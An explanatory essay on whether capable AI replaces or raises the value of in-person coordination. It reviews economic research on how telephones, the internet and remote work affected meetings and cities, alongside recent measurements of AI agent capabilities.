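# Does capable AI replace in-person human coordination or make it more valuable?

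## What the question means

In-person coordination means agreeing, teaching, judging or planning together in the same place. For example, a surgeon guides a trainee's hand, two founders decide over lunch who will own what, or a bank sends someone to look at a factory before lending the owner money. Such meetings help explain where economic activity is located. Firms and workers cluster in cities despite high rents, partly because people tend to produce more when they are close to others in their trade. Economists call this clustering, and the productivity gains from it, *agglomeration*.

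Capable AI now supplies some of what people used to meet for, such as explanations, second opinions and sometimes finished work. This has led to two opposite expectations. One is that people with a good AI will have less reason to meet, and big cities will lose some of their appeal. The other is that meeting people will become more valuable. The economist Tyler Cowen holds the second view and, according to Fortune (2026), has moved away from writing and towards mentoring and public speaking.

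The answer matters for more than office rents. Fairly few people have much *influence over AI*, meaning the ability to change how companies build, release and use advanced systems or how governments regulate them. If those people make decisions by meeting in person, then AI's effect on meetings will also affect how many others get a say.

### Substitutes and complements

Demand for a thing falls when a *substitute* for it gets cheaper or better, and rises when a *complement* does. When film streaming gets cheaper, some people stay at home instead of going to the cinema, so streaming is a substitute. When the evening bus gets cheaper, more people go, so the bus is a complement. But streaming can also increase demand for the cinema, because someone who watches the first two films of a series at home may buy a ticket for the third. Whether streaming is a substitute or a complement overall depends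 on which effect is bigger, and only evidence can settle that.

Communication technology can also both replace in-person meetings and lead to more of them. *Information Technology and the Future of Cities* (Gaspar and Glaeser, 1996) models people who make contacts and choose whether to meet each one electronically or face to face. In the model, better telecommunications move some relationships from face-to-face to electronic meetings, but they also lead some people to make more contacts, many of whom they meet in person. The paper's data suggested that telecommunications complement meeting in person, or at least are not a strong substitute for it. Glaeser still uses this vocabulary in *Will New Transportation Technologies Increase Urban Density* (2026), where he expects self-driving cars to complement city life as long as they do not add too much traffic. His reason is that they make travel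 time less burdensome, and people in big, dense places spend more time travelling.

AI is a substitute for in-person coordination if it leads people to meet less. It is a complement if it leads people to meet more or makes each meeting more valuable. Many arguments go wrong by treating more meetings and more valuable meetings as the same thing.

### Number, value and access

The number of in-person meetings, the value of each one, and who has access to them can change independently.

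The value of a meeting is what a person gains by holding it instead of using the next best alternative, which may be a phone call, an email or a question to an AI.

Suppose a buyer for a furniture maker visits a timber supplier twelve times a year, at $300 a trip. Ten trips are for routine questions about grades and delivery, and each is worth $500 more to her than sending an email. On the other two she negotiates the year's contracts, and each of those is worth $5,000 more. Then she gets an AI that answers the routine questions nearly as well as the supplier did. A routine trip now gains her perhaps $50, less than the $300 cost, so she stops making them. Her meetings fall from twelve to two, and their average value rises from $1,250 to $5,000.

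The contract meetings have not changed. The average rose only because the low-value meetings dropped out, and the total value of her meetings fell from $15,000 to $10,000.

A different change would make each contract meeting worth more. Suppose forged emails and faked video calls become so common that she can no longer trust an offer made at a distance. A visit might then gain her $9,000 over the remote alternative, and her two remaining meetings would be worth $18,000 together, more than the old twelve. She would be no better off, because the visits gained value only by the remote alternative getting worse. So it isn't always good news about AI when meetings matter more, though people often present it that way.

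The question also covers who gets to attend in-person meetings. Suppose the buyer used to take a junior colleague on routine trips, where he met the supplier's people and learned the trade. If those trips end and only the contract talks remain, her meetings are better on average, but he has none, because nobody takes a junior colleague to contract talks.

Published arguments often conflate how much in-person gatherings are worth with how often they happen. The Korea Times opinion piece *AI is making human connection more valuable than ever* (2026) bases its claim about value partly on people increasingly seeking out events, travel and shared experiences. But attendance can also rise because flights get cheaper or incomes grow, even if each event is worth the same as before. Separating the two quantities can also resolve a disagreement. In *How will AI affect cities and travel?*, Cowen (2025)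 quotes an exchange with Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. Clark expects places with a specialism, such as Chicago with its high-frequency trading, to keep benefiting from professionals who gather to swap ideas. Cowen replies that AI makes him want either to stay at home or to go somewhere very distant, and that a 35-minute drive to Washington appeals to him less than it did. Both could be right, because Clark is talking about what a gathering is worth to specialists, while Cowen, who calls himself an outlier, is talking about how often he goes out.

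### What people meet for

"Meeting" covers several activities, and AI may well replace some of them while raising the value of others.

People meet to pass on know-how. *Codified knowledge* is knowledge that someone has written down or stored, so others can copy it without the holder's help. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people can use but cannot fully put into words, and usually learn by working beside someone who has it. Some know-how passes between people who never pay each other for it, such as engineers at neighbouring firms who drink in the same bar. Economists call this a *knowledge spillover*, and it is one of their main explanations for agglomeration.

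People also meet to ask for help, which overlaps with learning but has a social side. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) notes that exchanging help with colleagues can be slow and effortful and can leave people feeling vulnerable, yet it is characteristic of stronger and more trusting teams. An AI can supply an answer, but asking a colleague can also strengthen the relationship a little.

Teams meet to split up a job, hand over the pieces and settle who holds the *decision rights*, the authority to decide how an asset, a team or a system is used. One person who can do the whole job with AI has nothing to hand over, but somebody still has to hold the decision rights.

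Meeting in person also helps people check whether someone is trustworthy. Part of this check relies on what economists call a *costly signal*, an action that shows a quality because it is harder for people who lack it. For example, a supplier can show a customer around the factory, which would be very hard for a swindler who has no factory.

Finally, people meet to trade *private information*, which some people know but have not published, so an AI trained on public text lacks it. When the few people who control large firms, funds or governments trade this information and also make agreements, this is *elite coordination*.

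A single meeting can serve all five purposes, which makes AI's effect harder to predict. The furniture buyer's routine trips were for know-how, but they also built trust and brought her gossip about competitors. When AI removed the stated reason for going, she lost those benefits too. So a meeting can disappear even when AI serves only one of its purposes.

### How AI differs from the telephone and the internet

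Most of the evidence on how technology affects meeting in person comes from the telephone, email and video calls, which connect two people. A call is useful only if somebody picks up, and it uses that person's time as well as the caller's. The internet added many written answers, but a web page cannot respond when the reader is still confused.

Gaspar and Glaeser compared learning in person, over the phone and from a written source. In their models, interactive communication has the advantage when ideas are complicated. In 1996 an interactive source meant a person, so this result counted in favour of human contact for difficult subjects. It no longer does so by itself, because AI also responds to a confused reader.

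The difference also weakens the best-known reason to expect AI to complement in-person meetings. In Gaspar and Glaeser's model, better communication technology leads to more meetings because it creates more contact between people. Asking an AI a question creates no contact with another person, so it can't lead to a meeting in this way. AI might still lead to more meetings in other ways, such as by freeing people's time or making a distant trip more rewarding, but those effects need their own evidence, separate from the evidence on the telephone.

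Question-and-answer websites show how technology can go from connecting people to answering their questions directly. Stack Exchange, a network of such sites, lets people with a problem reach strangers who can solve it. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) describes AI as competing with those strangers along two dimensions, how reliable the information is and how much the social exchange matters. On that account, AI has the advantage when its answers are reliable and the social exchange doesn't matter, while people keep an advantage when a question depends on context or on dealing with someone. The same two dimensions are a reasonable first guess at when AI could replace meetings.

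AI can also imitate a person. Telephone fraud is old, but a human fraudster could talk to only one victim at a time. Software that produces a familiar voice or face removes that limit and undermines trust in the calls and video that had been replacing visits. So AI can lead to fewer meetings by answering questions, but this loss of trust can also make meetings more valuable, an effect the telephone had only weakly.

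### What AI agents can do in December 2026

A chatbot of 2023 mostly answered one message at a time. The systems that matter now are *AI agents*, which use tools to carry out tasks of many steps by themselves. They are usually measured by a method from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, run agents on the same tasks, and work out the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this "time horizon" measures how hard a task is for people, and the agent itself typically finishes several times faster. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025. At the start of 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and a model released soon afterwards reached about twelve, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026),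 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's staff updated the measurements in November, in a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, they found that recent models can finish tasks with checkable answers that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Studies of AI at work from before March 2025 therefore tested a much weaker helper than people have today.

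Agents do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI tests that METR could use, and judged none of the results useful. Ordinary office work is also harder for agents than the benchmark. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Faisal reports a calculation by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal company data to estimate the length of real task that agents complete 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while extrapolating from METR's chart would have given roughly five and eleven hours.

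Inside AI companies, the division of labour already looks different. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

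AI agents do better on benchmarks than in offices partly because office work relies on what people learn in meetings. METR gives its agents and human testers self-contained tasks with clear instructions, and compares the result to the work of a new hire or a freelancer. Most real work, according to METR, draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with the project, and much of it involves dealing with other people. Colleagues pick up much of this context from each other in person. A firm can give an agent some of it by writing more down or recording meetings, but these records don't capture what people cannot put into words.

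## How the telephone and the internet changed meeting in person

Cities kept growing even though many writers in the 1990s expected the internet to make big cities pointless, because people could now exchange information without living near each other. But cities grow for many reasons, so their growth doesn't show whether people meet more or less than they would have without the telephone and the internet. Economists have studied that question with a model of how people choose between calling and meeting, and with data on phone lines, internet use, travel and city sizes, which are much less clear than the model.

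### Why a better telephone can lead to more meetings

*Are Internet and Face-to-Face Contacts Substitutes or Complements?* (Cuberes, 2013) describes the four choices people make in Gaspar and Glaeser's model. An architect, for example, first decides whether to do a project alone or try one with someone else, such as an engineer she has just heard of. The return on a joint project depends on how well they suit each other, which she learns only after they start. She then decides whether to keep working with him. If she does, she chooses whether to work by telephone or in person, and finally how much time to put in.

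Meeting in person takes a fixed amount of time for travel and setup, but after that an hour together achieves more than an hour on the phone. So the trip is worth the architect's time for a very good partner, but not for a middling one.

A simple version of the algebra gives the point at which she switches. Let *q* be the quality of the match, *c* the value of an hour of her time, *s* the hours she loses to travel, and *p* and *m* the amount of work that an hour achieves by phone and in person, with *m* larger than *p*. Suppose a relationship pays *q* times twice the square root of the work the two of them do, so that each extra hour adds less than the one before. (Gaspar and Glaeser don't fix the exact shape, only that extra work adds less and less.) Then the best she can do by phone is worth q²p/c to her, and the best she can do in person is worth q²m/c − cs. The two are equal when

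q = c × √(s / (m − p))

and she travels only for matches better than that.

A better telephone raises the cutoff. When *c*, *s* and *p* are 1 and *m* is 2, the cutoff is 1. If *p* rises to 1.5, the cutoff rises to about 1.4, so every relationship with a quality between 1 and 1.4 moves to the phone. If *p* reached 2, no match would be good enough to justify a trip. Gaspar and Glaeser rule that out by assuming that an hour in person always achieves more than an hour on the phone. In *Ubiquitous digital technologies and spatial structure; an update*, Tranos and Ioannides (2021) call this the critical assumption and think the prediction would reverse without it. They also note that video calls are far better than they were in the late 1990s, so the assumption is now less safe.

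The better telephone also raises what the architect can expect from joint projects, so she tries more of them. Some of the new partners turn out to be very good, and she takes the train to see them. Whether she spends more time meeting in person overall depends on how many partners she adds, which can't be determined from the algebra alone.

In a column carried by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2023), the economist Paul Krugman describes writing a book in the 1990s with Masahisa Fujita, who was in Kyoto, and Anthony Venables, who was in London. They did much of the work by emailing chapter drafts, then spent about a week together in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to finish it. Krugman thinks that without the internet they probably couldn't or wouldn't have written the book together, and the other two would have had no reason to fly to America.

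The model does not, however, support the idea that technology makes each meeting more valuable. For a partner of quality 2, with the same numbers as before, working in person is worth 7 to the architect and working by the old telephone is worth 4, so meeting him gains her 3. The better telephone raises the value of working by phone to 6 and leaves the value of working in person at 7, so meeting him gains her only 1. She may well hold more meetings than before, but each gains her less compared with working by phone.

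Panayides and Kern (2005), in *Information Technology and the Future of Cities: An Alternative Analysis*, reach almost the same conclusions from a simpler model. Gaspar and Glaeser's architect uses either the phone or meetings for each partner, whereas people in Panayides and Kern's model choose how much of each to use, which is closer to how most people work. The effect of cheaper calls on meetings then depends on the *cross-price elasticity*, the percentage by which people change how much they meet when telecommunications get one percent more expensive. If it is positive, calls and meetings are substitutes, so people meet less when calls get cheaper. If it is negative, cheaper calls lead to more meetings, and cities grow. With an elasticity of −0.2, for instance, a 10% fall in the cost of calls would raise the number of meetings by about 2%.

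The elasticity is convenient because researchers could try to estimate it. But it combines the meetings that phone calls replace with the meetings that new contacts lead to, so it doesn't show how big either effect is. It is also specific to one technology, so an estimate for telephone calls doesn't show how meetings respond when asking an AI gets cheaper.

### How many new contacts it takes

Suppose a sales engineer meets each of her 10 contacts four times a year, for a total of 40 meetings. If better phone service turns 30% of those meetings into calls, she has 28 left, an average of 2.8 per contact. At that rate, she needs about 14.3 contacts, 43% more than before, to get back to 40 meetings. These figures, and those that follow from them, are illustrative, not measured.

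If a share *x* of meetings moves to the phone, in-person meetings increase only if the number of contacts grows by more than 1/(1 − x) − 1. Contacts have to more than double if half of all meetings move, and more than quintuple if 80% move.

The calculation also somewhat overstates how much the telephone increases meetings, because it treats new contacts as being as good as old ones. That is true in Gaspar and Glaeser's model, where nobody knows how good a match is before trying it, but in practice people have often already found their best contacts. If the engineer meets each new contact only half as often as each old one, she needs nine new contacts instead of five to exceed 40 meetings.

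The effect of cheaper travel, like that of easier contact, depends on how much more people travel or communicate as a result. In the standard model of a city, cheaper commuting always spreads people out. In Glaeser's recent work on transport, people can choose how many trips to make, and if a 1% fall in the cost of a trip raises the number of trips by more than 1%, cheaper travel draws people towards the centre instead. He suspects that people respond more strongly than they used to, because more of their trips are now optional.

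Suppose a capable AI removes 20% of the sales engineer's reasons to contact anyone. For example, she now asks the AI whether a part would survive in salt water instead of calling or visiting a supplier. If the AI replaces calls and meetings in equal proportion, 22.4 of her 28 meetings are left. She would then need about 17.9 contacts, an increase of 79%, to get back to 40 meetings.

However, the AI might not replace calls and meetings in equal proportion. The engineer had 40 occasions to talk to someone. After the phone service improved, 12 of these were calls and 28 were meetings. The AI removes eight of the 40, which leaves between 20 and 28 of the meetings, depending on how many of the eight were calls.

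| What the AI removes | Meetings left | Growth in contacts she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (better telephone only) | 28 | 43% |
| Eight calls | 28 | 43% |
| A fifth of the calls and a fifth of the meetings | 22.4 | 79% |
| Eight meetings | 20 | 100% |

A chatbot that answers routine questions probably replaces mostly calls, because people had already stopped travelling to ask those, so it would hardly affect the number of meetings. An AI that can help with the harder things people still meet about would move her towards the bottom of the table.

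### Telephone calls and the people nearby

Gaspar and Glaeser presented evidence that people who use the telephone more also travel more, and that people mostly call others who live near them. Krugman recounts that business travel rose along with telephone use, although one might have expected calls to replace trips. He adds that business travel was recovering quickly in 2023, when video calls were widely available. Cuberes describes two studies that Gaspar and Glaeser relied on for the finding that most calls are local. Moyer (1977) found that more than 40% of American phone calls went to places within two miles of the caller, and more than 75% to places within six miles. Imagawa (1996) found that people in Japanese prefectures that were further apart made fewer and shorter calls to each other, after adjusting for the prefectures' population and income.

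People mostly phone those they can easily see, which makes it unlikely that calls are a close substitute for visits. This pattern is weaker evidence that cheaper calls *cause* visits. People phone their friends and have dinner with them, and they would do both even if calls cost twice as much. Neighbours also have more in common, which gives them more to talk about. Long-distance calls were far more expensive than local ones in the 1970s, so most calls would have been local whatever people preferred. The evidence from business travel has a similar problem, because phone use and travel both rise when people get richer.

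Cuberes repeated the distance test for the internet, where it costs the user no more to reach someone far away. He used 2008 data on traffic between pairs of cities, covering the busiest routes (30 in Europe, 20 in North America, 15 in Asia and five in Latin America). Traffic fell sharply with distance, even after he accounted for population, income, the number of internet users, and whether the two cities shared a country or a language. He concluded that the internet and meeting in person are more likely complements than substitutes.

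That test fixes the problem with prices, but much of the traffic between two cities isn't conversation between their residents. As Cuberes notes, someone in Japan who searches on Google may be exchanging data with a server in an American city without wanting any contact with that city. His data also cover only the busiest routes and don't separate business use from private use.

Some of the Canadian work he reviews comes closer to counting meetings. Veenhof and colleagues found in 2008 that heavy internet users spent less time face to face with people nearby, including their household, friends and relatives. That looks like substitution, although lonely people may just use the internet more. Mok and colleagues found in 2009 that distance made little difference to how often people emailed each other, except that they emailed more when they lived over 3,000 miles apart. People still met in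 person mostly with those who lived within about five miles.

### Telephone lines and the sizes of cities

Telephones may also affect where people live. If they make it less important to be near others, people should spread out from the biggest cities into smaller ones. Ioannides, Overman and colleagues (2007) tested this in *The Effect of Information and Communication Technologies on Urban Structure*, using data on 2,955 cities in 24 countries in Europe and North America between 1980 and 2000.

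They ranked each country's cities from largest to smallest and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of rank against the logarithm of population. With a slope of −1, the second city has half the largest city's population and the tenth has a tenth. A steeper slope means city sizes are more alike. The average slope was −1.37, which gives the tenth city nearly a fifth of the largest city's population.

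Countries with more phone lines per person had steeper slopes. The same was true within countries over time, and after controlling for income, trade, roads and several other factors. The estimates imply that an increase of one standard deviation in phone lines per person would reduce the number of cities with over a million people by about a fifth.

The causation could run the other way, since people who live spread out may want more telephones. To address this, the study used an *instrument*, meaning something that affects the number of phone lines but shouldn't otherwise affect where people live. The instrument was the structure of the telephone industry: whether a country had a state monopoly, a private monopoly or competing companies. The effect remained, but the instrument behaved a little strangely. State monopolies went with fewer phone lines when different countries were compared,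 but with more when a country was compared with itself over time. The study's explanation is that new private companies stopped using business customers' bills to subsidise household lines. That may be right, but the reversal makes the causal claim less secure than the size of the dataset suggests. The study also checked whether the industry's structure was standing in for competition in the economy as a whole, and allowing for that barely altered the result.

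Ioannides and colleagues write that phone lines lead to "a more concentrated distribution of city sizes", meaning that city sizes become more similar and people and jobs spread more evenly across the country. This suggests that telephones substitute for face-to-face contact. Cuberes lists the finding among the signs that telephones complement it, but that reading only makes sense if people have become more concentrated.

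This finding suggests that being in the biggest city became less of an advantage. Ioannides and colleagues interpret it this way, arguing that a firm with a phone can learn what others in its trade are doing without being next door. The finding doesn't show that people met less, since someone who moves from Paris to Lyon may see just as many people as before.

The study also estimated the internet's effect, which had the same direction as the telephone's but was only about a tenth as large and disappeared under the full set of checks. That isn't surprising, since the data stopped in 2000, when the internet was new.

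### The internet's two effects

Two early studies found that the internet was a substitute for cities in some ways and a complement in others.

In the Boston Fed's *Perspective on Cities and Communications Technology* (1997), Jed Kolko, then studying economics at Harvard, used American survey data to study who had email at work. Workers in the largest cities used email the most, even after he allowed for education. That looks like complementarity, because a technology that mainly replaced being near people should have caught on first in remote places. Yet between 1985 and 1993, the industries that used the most email, such as data processing and insurance, moved jobs from the largest cities to smaller ones, though not to the countryside. Kolko's explanation was that new technologies spread first in cities because people hear about them from other people, even if those technologies later make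 cities less necessary. The early complementarity might therefore give way to a more lasting substitution.

*Geography and the Internet* (Sinai and Waldfogel, 2004) used data on which Americans connected to the internet and what they bought there to separate how it complements local life from how it substitutes for it. Larger places had more online content about the local area, and people were more likely to connect where there was more of it, so living in a big city made the internet more useful. The internet also made up for what was missing nearby. Among places with the same amount of local content, people in the larger ones were less likely to connect, presumably because they had more to do offline. Black Americans were more likely to connect, relative to white Americans, where they made up a smaller part of the local population. People who lived further from bookshops and clothes shops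 did more of their spending on books and clothes online.

The people who gained most from using the internet in place of meeting in person were those with the least access to in-person contact. The same is probably true of AI. A young lawyer in a small town has nobody down the corridor to ask, so an AI would replace fewer of her conversations than it would for a lawyer at a big firm, and it would help her more.

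Two later studies by Tranos and Ioannides used many more years of internet data, but they contradict each other on the internet's effect. *ICT and cities revisited* (2020) extended the original work of Ioannides and colleagues and found that landlines, mobile phones and the internet had all spread people out across cities. *Ubiquitous digital technologies* (2021) also found that landlines had spread people out, but it found that the internet had concentrated them in the largest cities.

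They attribute the disagreement to different definitions of a city. The earlier work counted the population inside each city's own boundary. The 2021 paper used United Nations figures for whole urban areas, including suburbs, but only for those with at least 300,000 people. Suppose 100,000 people leave the city of Paris for its suburbs, while 50,000 people from small towns also move to the suburbs. The largest city has then shrunk if measured by its boundary but grown if measured by its urban area. The internet may have both drawn people into big urban regions and let them live further from the center, but the two papers can't establish that.

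The 2021 effect is also small. If internet use in a country rose from 1 person in 100 to 90 in 100, the estimate implies that the slope of its city sizes would change by roughly 0.005. The slopes in the data run from about −0.7 to −1.9. In the United States, the slope moved from −0.97 in 2000 to −1.08 in 2017, a change more than twenty times as large, as city sizes became more alike. So even if the estimate is right, the internet had very little effect on how a country's people are distributed among its big cities.

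Tranos and Ioannides also studied two countries more closely. They estimated that an extra ten percentage points of households with internet would have moved a US city up nine places in the population ranking between 2013 and 2018, and that 10% faster downloads would have moved a town in England and Wales up four places between 2011 and 2018. For the American study, they used the 2005 share of residents with degrees as an instrument, which is questionable because cities with many graduates may grow for reasons unrelated to the internet. They then added a second instrument and tested whether the two were valid. They treat the resulting p-value of 0.02 as a pass, but it is a failure by the usual 5% standard.

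They interpret both results as showing that the internet strengthens the advantages of cities. A town that moves up the ranking because of its fast internet has become more attractive, but perhaps to people who want to work from home there. In England and Wales the effect was also stronger in smaller and less dense places, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the internet mainly helps people who are already close together.

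### Detroit and New York

Averages over all cities may hide the most important point, that cheaper communication affected different kinds of work differently. Glaeser and Ponzetto (2010), in *Did the Death of Distance Hurt Detroit and Help New York?*, start from the fact that of the twenty US cities with more than 450,000 people in 1950, all but three had shrunk by 1980. Some later recovered and others didn't. In 1977 the average worker in Wayne County, which contains Detroit, earned slightly more than the average worker in Manhattan, but by 2002 the Wayne County average was less than 60% of Manhattan's.

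In their model, some people invent new products, some manufacture them, and some work in a traditional sector such as farming. Inventors locate in the city because they gain the most from being close to each other and need the least land. When communication is poor, a factory does better near the people who design its products and run its business, even though city land is expensive. When communication gets cheaper, the factory can move somewhere with cheap land and its managers can run it from a distance. The city loses the factory's jobs, and its property prices fall.

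But the inventors gain, because their ideas can now be used in cheaper factories. Each new idea earns more, so more people take up inventing. The departing factories also free up land for the inventors. Once the last factory has gone, further improvements in communication raise the city's property prices. With two cities in the model, the inventors all gather in one, which does better than the other, where only manufacturing is left.

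The payroll data roughly fit Glaeser and Ponzetto's model. Manufacturing made up 55% of Wayne County's total payroll in 1977 and 20% in 2002. In Manhattan, finance, insurance and real estate made up 23% in 1977, and by 2002 finance and insurance alone made up nearly 40%. Cities with more people in highly educated occupations also had faster income growth between 1980 and 2000. Glaeser and Ponzetto call this evidence suggestive and regard the model as their main contribution. They don't measure the effect of cheaper communication, and other things also affected Detroit in those years, including competition from Japanese carmakers.

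The model also has implications for access. People differ in their ability to invent, and only the most able become inventors, so inequality within the city increases as inventing pays more, though the increase in the data was modest. Cheaper communication reduced the need for factory workers to be near their managers and increased the reward for being among the inventors.

### What carries over to AI

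These studies disagree partly because they measure different things: calls between neighbours, the populations of cities, jobs in email-using industries and the decision to get an internet connection. These are all related to how much people meet, but a technology could raise one and lower another. Few of the studies count meetings, and none measures what a meeting was worth. The telephone also seems to have spread people out more consistently than the internet did, so communication technologies may not all have the same effect. If so, an average of these results would be a poor guide to AI's effects, and it makes more sense to ask which of the mechanisms behind them also apply to AI.

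In Gaspar and Glaeser's model, the architect first chooses between working alone and trying a partner. A better telephone improves only the second option, which is why it leads to new contacts. AI improves both. Suppose that working alone is worth 80 to her and a joint project is worth 100 on average, so she looks for a partner. If AI raises the value of working alone to 120 and the average value of a joint project to 115, she works alone, even though AI has made joint projects better as well.

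She also loses the chance to find excellent partners, which those averages don't show. In the model, she can only discover an excellent partner by trying one. If she stops trying, she and the engineer who would have been worth a train journey every month never find each other. AI could then reduce the number of very valuable meetings as well as routine ones. This would happen slowly, and people wouldn't notice because they would still be meeting the good partners they already had.

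AI works like a better telephone when people use it to find others, but not when they use it to get answers or finish the work. For example, an AI agent that searches for suppliers abroad, writes to them in their own language and arranges a first call does for the sales engineer what the telephone did, and more cheaply. Most AI products now serve both uses, so the effect on in-person meetings depends partly on which grows faster.

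Kolko's point about timing is a reason to be cautious about the first data on AI. If people in big cities with many contacts use AI more than others do, that could be because AI complements meeting in person, or because they heard about it first, as they did with email. Tranos and Ioannides make a related criticism of the early internet studies, several of which used data from around 2000, when only about half of Americans were online. City sizes also change slowly, because houses last a long time and moving is expensive, so any effect of AI on them may take years to show.

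Most people who expect AI to make meeting in person more valuable are probably thinking of a comparison like Detroit and New York. On that view, AI takes over routine production, as distant factories did, and the people who have the ideas become more valuable and crowd closer together. This depends on inventors still needing each other. In Glaeser and Ponzetto's model they do, because the telephone can't invent anything. If AI takes over much of the inventing too, the model no longer gives a reason for the inventors' city to gain.

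## What working in the same room adds

Glaeser and Ponzetto's model of Detroit and New York assumes that inventors do better near each other. The pandemic made it possible to test ideas like that. *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, by Yang, Holtz and colleagues, reports that at most 5% of Americans worked from home more than three days a week before the pandemic, and that as many as 37% may have been working from home full-time by April 2020. Most of them kept the same job and colleagues, so anything that got worse may have depended on working in the same room.

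This comes close to measuring the value of meeting in person. In 2020 the best alternative was video calls and instant messages, which were much better than the telephones Gaspar and Glaeser had in mind. The losses in these studies are therefore relative to fairly good technology.

### Separating the room from the pandemic

When offices closed in 2020, schools closed too, and many people were ill, frightened or looking after someone. If a team's work got worse that April, the cause may have been childcare or illness rather than working apart.

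Researchers usually separate the effect of sitting together from the pandemic's other effects by comparing teams that sat together before the pandemic with teams that were already spread out. Suppose engineers who sit together leave 10 comments a week on each other's code, and engineers on a team spread over several sites leave 8. Once everybody works from home, the first team leaves 7 and the second leaves 6.5. The spread-out team's drop of 1.5 is an estimate of the pandemic's other effects. The team that sat together dropped by 3, so the remaining 1.5 is an estimate of what sitting together had added. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*.

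The method works only if the pandemic would otherwise have affected both teams equally. People who already worked apart may have had better equipment at home, or different jobs. No comparison of this kind can correct for the fact that colleagues who went home in 2020 already knew each other. They probably relied for a while on habits and friendships from the office. A firm whose people have never met might do worse, and it could take years to find out.

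### Feedback and training

The most detailed evidence on training comes from *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023, revised June 2026), a working paper on software engineers at a large American online retailer. Colleagues there must review important code before it goes into use, and they leave written comments online. Between August 2019 and December 2020, 1,055 engineers made 29,809 changes to the firm's main code and received 174,014 comments.

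Emanuel and colleagues compared engineers whose teams sat together in one building with engineers whose teams were split between two buildings on the same campus, a ten-minute walk apart. Teams were often split because there was no free desk near the team when somebody joined. While the offices were open, engineers on the one-building teams got 23.9% more comments on each code change than engineers on the split teams. After the offices closed, the gap shrank to 7.1%. Following the same engineers over time, the researchers estimate that no longer sitting together reduced the comments engineers received by 18.3%, or about one and a half per change.

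The whole drop in comments came from teammates. If the one-building teams had lost comments because their work happened to need more reviewing before the pandemic, they should also have lost comments from people outside the team.

Reviewers had always written these comments online and could do so just as easily at home, but sitting together seems to have made people more willing to ask questions. On one-building teams, engineers asked 48.4% more follow-up questions while the offices were open, and they got comments from a wider range of colleagues. The absolute increase is small, about one extra question for every eight changes, but roughly half of the effect came through these exchanges. So meeting in person and writing online were complements here, because colleagues who already worked together wrote to each other more when they sat together. Gaspar and Glaeser's model instead attributes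 the complementarity to new contacts.

Engineers on teams split between the two buildings, a ten-minute walk apart, received no more feedback than engineers on teams spread across the country. Walking to the daily team meeting and back took longer than the meeting itself, which lasted ten to fifteen minutes. Most teams also had an informal rule that if one person joined by video, everybody did. One distant colleague could therefore move the whole meeting to video, and pairs in the same building exchanged 14.5% less feedback when even one teammate was in the other building. A small drop in the number of people in the room can thus reduce how much the others benefit from being there.

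Engineers with the most to learn gained the most from sitting with their team. Those under 29 and recent hires got much more feedback, and so did women. Engineers who were neither young nor new to the firm got about the same amount wherever they sat. When the offices closed, women from one-building teams lost 3.7 more comments per change than women from split teams. Among men, the difference was 1.0. Women also got feedback from fewer people once they couldn't ask in person, while the number of people giving men feedback barely fell.

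More comments are useful only if they lead to better code or better engineers. Emanuel and colleagues had no data on code quality from before the closures, so they studied the firm's return to the office. Under a rule of three office days a week (engineers actually came in for 1.9), engineers whose whole team was on the same site were 1.4 percentage points less likely to make a change so faulty that somebody had to undo it immediately. Such changes were 3.5% of the total, so this is a big improvement, and it was nearly twice as big for new hires.

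That could mean that reviewers who sit nearby catch more mistakes. Better evidence of learning is that engineers who had sat with their teams before the pandemic kept writing better code at home, when everyone was getting similar amounts of feedback. The longer they had sat together, the better their code was. Engineers weren't randomly assigned to teams, so some of this may reflect who was on which team, but the estimates adjust for age, time at the firm and type of work.

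Senior engineers got less of their own coding done when their whole team worked in one building. While the offices were open, those on one-building teams made 0.76 fewer changes a month to the main code than those on split teams, a large gap given that the typical engineer makes only about two. The difference disappeared once the offices closed. When Emanuel and colleagues presented their results at the firm, a senior engineer called them "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home and had worried that it was because she was mentoring less.

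The firm also changed whom it hired. More than half of the engineers it hired while the offices were open were under 29, compared with less than a third of those it hired while they were closed. Training juniors had become harder, so it hired people whom other firms had trained. When it did train juniors, it didn't keep all of the benefit. By the end of the closures, almost a quarter of the engineers from one-building teams had left for better jobs, compared with a sixth of those from split teams.

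Emanuel and colleagues think something similar happened nationally. Between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, unemployment rose by 0.88 percentage points among American graduates under 29 in occupations that people can do from home, while it fell slightly among older graduates in the same occupations. No such gap opened in jobs that need people on site. They calculate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates. This estimate is much less certain than the evidence from the retailer, because it assumes that remote work caused the entire gap, and a slump in technology hiring that hit beginners hardest would produce the same pattern. AI is a less likely cause in these years, because the gap appeared before generative AI spread and remains after they adjust for each occupation's exposure to it.

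### New ideas

In a randomized experiment, Melanie Brucks of Columbia and Jonathan Levav of Stanford put 602 people into random pairs, had some pairs meet in a room and others by video, and asked them to think of new uses for a product such as a frisbee or bubble wrap. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Andrews, 2022) reports that the pairs in the same room came up with 15% to 20% more ideas. Brucks and Levav then repeated the test with 1,490 engineers at a multinational company, who had an incentive because the company might develop their ideas. The pairs who met in person again had about 15% more ideas, and their ideas differed more from each other.

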